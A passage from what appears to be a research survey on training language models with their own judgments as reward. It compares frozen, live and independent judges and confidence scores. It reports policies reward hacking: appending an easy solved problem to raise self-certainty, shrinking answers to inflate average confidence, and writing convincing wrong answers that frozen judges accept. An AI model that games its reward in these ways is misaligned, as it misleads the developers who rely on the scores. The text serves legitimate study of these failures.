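2. Each solution earns a blend of the ordinary vote and the soft vote. The more confident the copies jointly are in the winner, the more the ordinary vote counts.
3. When that confidence is low, the program trains on fewer of the solutions that gave the winning answer.

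After training, the program merges the copies' weights into one model.

On competition math, two copies brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 37.5 percent, compared with 35.3 for the best other self-rewarding method and 38.9 for training with the answer key. On arithmetic, four copies reached 71.5 percent, compared with 57.4 for the plain vote, and most of that gain came from pooling the votes. But training with the answer key reached 93.2 percent. Tan and colleagues generated the arithmetic problems themselves to make sure the model had not seen them, so the larger gap on arithmetic may be a better guide to how much error remains.

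The copies were also only partly independent. In the main math run, the joint vote was 4.9 percentage points more accurate than the average copy about 40 percent of the way through training, but only 2.1 points more accurate at the end.

### Confidence rewards and shrinking answers

Agreement is hard to define for computer programs because two correct programs can look different. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, therefore tested only confidence rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, on 6,753 programming problems. Besides average log-probability, they rewarded low uncertainty about the next token, a large gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's predictions are from giving every token equal probability.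 Self-certainty comes from Intuitor, a method whose developers also compared live and frozen scorers.

Under all four rewards, average answer length fell from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. In a run that rewarded programs for passing tests, answers still averaged about 5,300 tokens. The models trained on confidence also used fewer words associated with reasoning and repeated themselves more.

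An average over tokens can favor short answers because leaving out low-probability tokens raises it. Suppose a solution has 100 routine tokens with a log-probability of −0.1 each and 50 tokens of exploration with −1.0 each. The average is −0.4. Leaving out the exploration raises it to −0.1, even if the model needed the exploration to solve the problem. Repeated phrases also raise the average because they are easy to predict.

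Shortening the answers somewhat helped at first. The reward for low uncertainty brought accuracy to 16.6 percent at step 30, while training on test results reached 15.4 percent at step 100. The starting answers were close to the limit of 8,192 tokens, so many had probably been cut off before the program was complete. Accuracy then leveled off or fell, and with self-certainty it fell to 9.3 percent by step 200. Confidence rose for both correct and incorrect programs, which made it less useful for telling them apart.

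Jin and colleagues also switched the reward from confidence to test results partway through training, then trained for 40 more steps. A model switched after 50 steps of self-certainty training reached 15.1 percent, but one switched after 105 steps reached only 12.0 percent. They conclude that the damage from long training on confidence is difficult to reverse. That seems right for self-certainty, but a model trained to have low uncertainty recovered to 14.8 percent when switched after 105 steps, close to the 15.1 percent it reached when switched after 50.

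Confidence rewards and majority-vote rewards can also damage different abilities. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that when a model trained on math with a confidence reward collapsed, its scores on coding and general knowledge fell too. When a model trained with majority voting collapsed, those scores stayed about the same, possibly because it had only learned to put a fixed wrong answer at the end of otherwise normal reasoning. But majority voting can damage the reasoning too, since Shafayat and colleagues' model produced fragments of text after it collapsed.

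Answers can also shrink on tasks other than code. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026), which combines confidence with self-verification, average answer length fell to around 1,000 and the answers became more alike. Adding a reward for correct answers of unusual length raised the average to between 1,500 and 2,500.

In Yuan and colleagues' run with a written judge, by contrast, answers more than doubled in length. Which way length drifts depends on what the reward overvalues. Judges often give higher scores for added material, whereas confidence rewards are higher for text that is easy to predict, and a vote depends only on the final answer. A length penalty that restrains a policy trained on written judgments would worsen the drift in one trained on confidence.

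## Comparisons of live, frozen and independent judges

Majority voting became much more stable when Shafayat and colleagues took the vote once, before training, and kept the winners as fixed labels. A developer might hope for the same from a written judge by copying the model at the start, freezing the copy and letting it do all the scoring. But separating the judge from the policy can involve three different changes, which protect against different things:

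- Freezing the judge's weights keeps the judge from becoming more lenient. The policy can still learn which faults this judge overlooks.
- Using a different model removes errors that come from shared weights, such as a bonus for the model's own style. Errors that language models have in common remain.
- Making the verdict independent of the candidate answer, for example by having the judge solve the problem with the candidate hidden, keeps the answer's wording from persuading the judge. The judge can still get the problem wrong.

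In Zhou's experiments, a panel from three model families still accepted most wrong answers, whereas hiding the candidate prevented the inflation.

A short calculation shows what freezing alone can do. Let $q_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting judge accepts answer $y$, let $q_t(y)$ be the same probability after $t$ training steps, and let $\mathbb{E}_t$ be the average over the wrong answers that the policy writes at step $t$. The false-positive rate then changes by

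$$\mathbb{E}_t[q_t] - \mathbb{E}_0[q_0] = \big(\mathbb{E}_t[q_0] - \mathbb{E}_0[q_0]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_t[q_t] - \mathbb{E}_t[q_0]\big).$$

The first bracket is the change in the answers, as scored by the starting judge, and the second is the change in the judge. Suppose a live judge accepts 50 percent of wrong answers at the start and 90 percent at the end, and the starting judge would accept 75 percent of the final ones. The answers then account for 25 points of the rise and the judge's drift for 15. Freezing the judge sets the second bracket to zero but doesn't limit the first, which may even grow because the policy now has a fixed target.

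### Confidence scores from frozen and live weights

The most direct comparison of frozen and live scoring used confidence instead of written judgments. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a model for self-certainty. For an answer of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, this is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)\right],$$

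where $p_t(v)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $v$ at position $t$. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the bracket is 0 when all four are equally likely, 0.43 when one has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 when one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 math problems. The reward was the self-certainty of each answer, computed by the fixed starting model in one run and by the current policy in another. Around step 100 of the run with the fixed scorer, the policy learned to append a second problem, already solved, to its answer. Answers suddenly grew much longer and validation accuracy collapsed. The run scored by the current policy stayed stable.

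The exploit works because the score is an average over tokens. Suppose a real solution has 100 tokens with an average certainty of 12, and the appended problem has 200 easy tokens with an average of 18. Appending the problem raises the score from 12 to 16. The frozen scorer gives this higher score throughout training, so the policy has plenty of time to learn the exploit.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the live scorer's stability to its changing along with the policy. Plausibly, if the policy becomes surer of its ordinary solutions until they also average 18, appending an easy problem no longer raises the score. On Qwen2.5-3B, live scoring raised accuracy on MATH500 from 54.4 to 61.2 percent, compared with 63.6 percent for training with an answer key.

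With live scoring, the policy hacked the reward and its performance collapsed when the researchers optimized self-certainty directly as a loss instead of using it to rank sampled answers. A direct loss can raise the model's confidence in a given text without changing the text, which resembles reinforcing a grade the model wrote itself. Africa and Ting likewise saw less inflation when the model's grade did not set the reward.

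Later runs also gave evidence that a live scorer can be unsafe even when it only ranks answers. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with Intuitor. All three improved early and then got worse to varying degrees. In the runs they report for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, self-certainty kept rising while validation accuracy on math fell to zero.

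A live scorer can fail because it changes with the policy. If the policy begins to favor a wrong method, its predictions along that method become more confident, and the method's score can rise even if the text stays the same. A frozen scorer would at least have given that text the same score as before.

The two studies are compatible, because a method can be stable on one model during one run and collapse on another model or with more training. Lu and colleagues had no frozen scorer, so their runs don't show whether a live or a frozen scorer fails sooner. They do show that the results depend heavily on stopping in time. At the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, Intuitor had raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on 12 benchmarks from 39.2 to 43.5 percent, but finding that checkpoint requires labeled answers, which the method is supposed to do without.

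Lu and colleagues suspected that averaging an answer's certainty scores loses too much information, so they trained separate models using only part of those scores as the reward. Rewarding the most certain tenth of the tokens produced fast gains and then a large decline, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the early gain. Their own method sorts an answer's token scores, compares several sections of the sorted list with the same sections for the other answers, and rewards the answer only if it beats at least three quarters of them. On all three models, the method's final checkpoint did better than Intuitor's best one. The model in training still produced the certainty scores, so the improvement came from changing what the score measured, not from freezing the judge.

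### A teacher that follows the policy slowly

*Co-rewarding* tested a compromise between live and frozen labels. A second copy of the model, the teacher, answers each question several times, and its majority answer becomes the label for the policy. After each step, the program moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the policy's:

$$\text{teacher} \leftarrow \alpha\cdot\text{teacher} + (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{policy}.$$

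With $\alpha = 0.99$, 100 such steps leave 37 percent of the weight on the original teacher. The program raises $\alpha$ during training, so the teacher follows quickly at first and hardly moves at the end.

The researchers report stable training without collapse. Accuracy gains over a majority vote were modest. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the slow teacher reached 80.8 percent on MATH500 and 53.5 percent on a set of competition problems, compared with 79.8 and 49.1 percent for the vote. On the 2024 AIME, it scored slightly lower than the vote, at 14.5 percent against 15.8 percent.

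Something other than the slower weights may have stabilized these runs, because each label also came from different samples than the ones it graded. A second version of the method kept the current weights and changed only the question. It used the majority answer to a reworded problem as the label for the original, and vice versa. This version was also stable and reached 81.2 percent on MATH500. A wrong answer that depends on one wording gets no support from the label produced with the other, even though both labels come from the live policy.

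All of these labels came from counting final answers, so neither version shows what happens when an answer's wording can persuade the judge.

### Twelve policies against frozen judges

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested judges that were separate models from the policy and whose weights never changed. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, briefly trained on 2,000 worked solutions to grade-school math problems. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a rescaled version of the judge's preference for "Yes". Wang then used GRPO to train the policies on 5,473 other problems, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

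Wang ran 12 pairings of policy and judge with two to four random seeds each, and checked the policies on 200 held-out problems. The table compares the start of training with step 150. Judge accuracy is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, which would be 50 percent for guessing.

| Judge | Policy | Judge accuracy at start | Answers accepted | Answers correct | Depth of hacking |
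|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 74.0% | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 67.7% | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 84.4% | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 80.8% | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 88.5% | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 87.3% | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 76.2% | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
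| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 69.7% | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 84.2% | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 75.9% | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.5B | 82.9% | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 70.2% | not recorded | 61% → 47% | 0.98 |

The last column measures how much of the available room the false-positive rate has used up. If $f_0$ is the rate at the start and $f$ the rate late in training, the depth is

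$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

A judge that accepts 40 percent of wrong answers at the start and 70 percent later has a depth of 0.5.

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Accuracy on the held-out problems was flat or lower in every pairing at step 150, and no pairing's average had risen by more than 4 points at any earlier check.

In the pairing closest to self-judging, the policy and the judge each had 1.5 billion parameters. The judge was the instruction-tuned version of the policy's starting model, and it solved 60.5 percent of the held-out problems, about the same as the policy before training. During training, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 78 to 99 percent while the policy's accuracy fell from 61 to 43 percent, so the judge–truth gap grew from 17 to 56 points. By the end, the frozen judge accepted nearly every wrong answer. Although the judge was not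 an exact copy of the policy, this is strong evidence that freezing the judge does not prevent reward hacking.

Most of the errors were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

To check whether the training recipe was at fault, Wang repeated it with the correct answers as the reward. On 500 held-out problems, the larger policy gained 5.4 points (95 percent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges were the reason it had failed to improve when they supplied the reward. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95 percent interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the better judges is weak evidence against them. The judges do explain its large falls, to 9 and 2 percent under two of the weak judges, because it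 stayed at 32 percent with correct answers as the reward.

Accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, but in the pairings that Wang checked, most of the rise was sharpening, meaning that the policy gave more probability to answers it already favored. Under the 3B judge, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled at random but by only about 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely next token, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The same sharpening occurred when the policy was rewarded for correct answers, so it isn't a sign of hacking.

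### Better judges, shallower hacking

Judges that were more accurate at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers by the end. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's starting accuracy and the depth of hacking was −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family, the larger judge also did better. Size predicted depth poorly across families. For the 0.5B policy, the depth was 0.37 with the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 with the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 with the 7B OLMo judge.

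A rival explanation is that the judge's lead over the policy matters more than the judge's own accuracy. Wang tested this on two pairs of runs chosen in advance. In one pair, the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge over the 1.5B policy. The run with the 3B judge still reached a depth of 0.5 after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the run with the 7B judge. The other pair differed in the same direction, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically.

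The difference matters for self-judging, where the judge and the policy have the same ability. If safety depends on the judge's own accuracy, stronger models should be safer judges of themselves. But Zhou's larger self-judging models were not clearly safer, perhaps because a stronger policy also writes more convincing errors.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained separate judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They found that when the judges scored answers without reasoning first, every policy eventually hacked them, and larger judges only delayed the hacking.

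In Wang's experiments, Llama 3.2 3B, a model from another family, regraded the wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Errors learned against the 1.5B judge hardly fooled Llama, with depths of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Errors learned against the 3B and 7B judges partly fooled it, with depths between 0.07 and 0.36, although the figures for the 7B judge include some correct answers that the grading program misread. A policy may learn exploits specific to a weak judge, which another model can spot, whereas the errors that get past a strong judge are mainly ones that look convincing to models in general.

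All of Wang's judges answered with a single word, without reasoning, and the experiment had no live judge for comparison. It shows how badly a frozen judge can fail, but a live one might have done worse.

### Frozen copies that gave useful feedback

Other frozen self-judges did help their policies. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions, using a method it describes as self-judging. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy. For each question, it received a rubric and marked each criterion as met or not.

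The method then distributes the reward over the answer's tokens. It computes how sensitive the judge's verdict is to each token and gives the most influential ones the largest share:

$$r_t = r\cdot\frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}, \qquad b_t = \nabla_{e_t}\log p_{\text{judge}}(\text{verdict})\cdot e_t.$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the whole answer, $e_t$ is the list of numbers that represents token $t$ inside the judge, and $\tau$ controls how concentrated the shares are.

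The researchers also trained the same policy with larger judges. A separate Qwen3-30B model graded the final answers:

| Judge during training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 | 34.3 |
| Frozen copy of the policy, 1.5B | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.3 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 45.2 |
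| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.7 | 34.5 | 56.8 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 45.9 | 36.3 | 55.4 | 43.5 | 45.3 |

Self-judging raised scores by about 10 points on average across the four tests, and replacing the frozen copy with a judge 20 times its size added only 0.7 points. The larger outside judge gave no automatic advantage, and neither did the Starling reward model in Wu and colleagues' study.

The rubrics probably explain much of this. They list what a good answer should contain, so the judge only has to check for each item, whereas Wang's judges had to find the errors themselves. The final grader also scored answers against rubrics, so an answer that met the criteria without being useful could score well in both training and the test. The gains persisted with a Mistral model as grader, so they are less likely to be due to a quirk of the Qwen grader. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues did not compare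 the judge's scores with an independent measure of quality as training went on. The token-level rewards could also make some exploits easier to learn, because a claim such as "this answer covers every point" receives much of the credit if it sways the judge.

A frozen copy worked less well as a judge on tasks that involve understanding people. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions about sentiment, humor, intentions and personal preferences. With a frozen copy as the judge, scores rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points on three of the four benchmarks and fell by 2.7 points on humor.

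In the researchers' own method, the same frozen copy instead writes tests to tell conflicting answers apart. If two answers differ on whether "Nice job" was praise or sarcasm, one test might be whether the speaker's tone matches the words. The copy then checks these tests against the recording or text, and the answer with the most support gets the reward. On the preference benchmark, this raised the score from 44.7 to 75.4 percent.

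That score depended on writing new tests as the policy's answers changed. In single runs, the preference benchmark score was 77.8 percent with new tests and 46.6 percent with fixed ones. On sentiment, which allows only a few possible answers, the scores were 71.7 percent with new tests and 69.4 percent with fixed ones. The judge's weights were frozen in all of these runs. The method also makes the verdict partly independent of the candidate answer. The answer can influence which tests it faces, but the copy checks each test against the recording or text, so the answer can't be used to argue that it passed.

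### Preferences that travel through the scores

A judge can also pass on preferences that have nothing to do with the task. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small Llama and Qwen models write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The judge was the same base model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by how likely it was to write that list itself. The policy never saw the animal's name or any text by the judge. After 80 steps, the researchers compared this policy with a second one whose judge preferred another animal.

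The policies' preferences differed in the same direction as their judges' in 17 of 46 usable combinations of model, animals and type of list, at a false-discovery rate of 5 percent. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animal names by about 7 percent, and the animals the policies actually named changed in only two of the 12 combinations checked for this.

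A preference can travel this way because the same weights produce the lists and the opinions about animals. Let $B$ be the policy's preference for one animal over the other. To a first approximation, one training step changes it by

$$\Delta B \approx \eta\sum_{c} A(c)\,\big[\nabla\log p(c)\cdot\nabla B\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A(c)$ is how far list $c$ scored above its group's average. The bracket measures how much making that list more likely also shifts the animal preference. If a judge happens to favor lists with a positive bracket, the preference moves toward its animal.

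Kim and Choi tested this by splitting the scores into the part that two judges shared and the part where they differed. Training on only the shared part removed the transfer in both combinations tested, although the policies changed just as much overall.

In these tests, transfer was detectable only when the judge was built on the policy's own base model. No combination met the criterion for transfer when the judge was a small model from the other family. Larger judges, with 8 billion parameters, showed no detectable transfer either, even when they came from the policy's own family. They still had the preference, and it still affected their scores, but it favored different lists.

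Kim and Choi then used judges whose prompts stated a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Six of 12 combinations had a detectable shift at the end of training, four toward the judge's preference and two away from it.

This transfer of preferences did not require a live judge, so freezing the judge would not prevent it, but using a judge with a different base model might. The experiments used scores based on likelihood, and written verdicts may carry less information about the judge's preferences. An exact frozen copy of the policy starts with the policy's own preferences, so it has no new ones to pass on. The risk arises when a developer gives the copy a persona or trains it separately as a judge.

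### A critic for a frozen judge

A frozen judge can also get help from the policy it is judging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style math problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. When the judge saw only the solution, its scores rose during training while its verdicts became less accurate, and the policy's accuracy eventually declined.

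In the debate version, the policy also plays a critic that argues against the solution before the judge decides. If six of eight judge votes favor the solution, the writer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer than without the critic, and peak accuracy was 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent. With an answer key as the reward, peak accuracy was 77.3 percent.

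Part of the added stability may come from slower training. The debate version used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower training can't easily explain the higher peak, though. The critic could also hack the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

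### Training the judge alongside the policy

Developers can also keep a judge up to date by training it on outside information, as Moonshot does with Kimi K2. *Cooper* (2025) updates the policy and a separate reward model in the same training step. Its reward model receives a reference answer, so the method doesn't test what happens when a model is trained only on its own judgments.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that sharing weights can even make hacking harder. Their model translates planning problems into a formal language, judges its translations and repairs the faulty ones. These three roles share about 95 percent of the parameters. A solver, a conventional program that searches for a plan, tests whether each translation works, and the judge learns to predict the result.

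Their theorem concerns a small training step that raises the writer's reward without making its answers more correct. It assumes that the direction of such gains is random across the parameters. If the writer is a separate model with $P$ parameters, the largest gain from a step of fixed size grows as $\sqrt{P}$. If the roles share weights and the step must leave the judge and the repairer unchanged, only the writer's $h$ private parameters can change, so the gain grows at most as $\sqrt{h}$. When one percent of the parameters are private, this limit is a tenth of the limit for a separate writer.

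The argument depends on the judge staying unchanged. That is a reasonable requirement in this system because the solver's results penalize a judge that becomes too lenient. An ordinary self-rewarding loop has no such penalty. Because its policy and judge share weights, a training step can make the judge more lenient toward the policy's errors, which raises the reward.

No study seems to have cleanly compared shared and separate weights for a policy and a judge that gives written judgments. A clean test would train the same starting policy several times, vary only whether the judge's weights update with the policy's, and check the answers against a hidden key. Intuitor's comparison used confidence scores instead of written judgments, and *Co-rewarding* used votes. Rentschler and Roberts tried both live weights and a frozen copy, but their reward was the probability of the word "Yes". The closest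 result is from a control experiment by Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, in which freezing the judge prevented most of the damage from verdicts they had deliberately flipped. Such planted errors may be easier to contain than errors the judge makes on its own.
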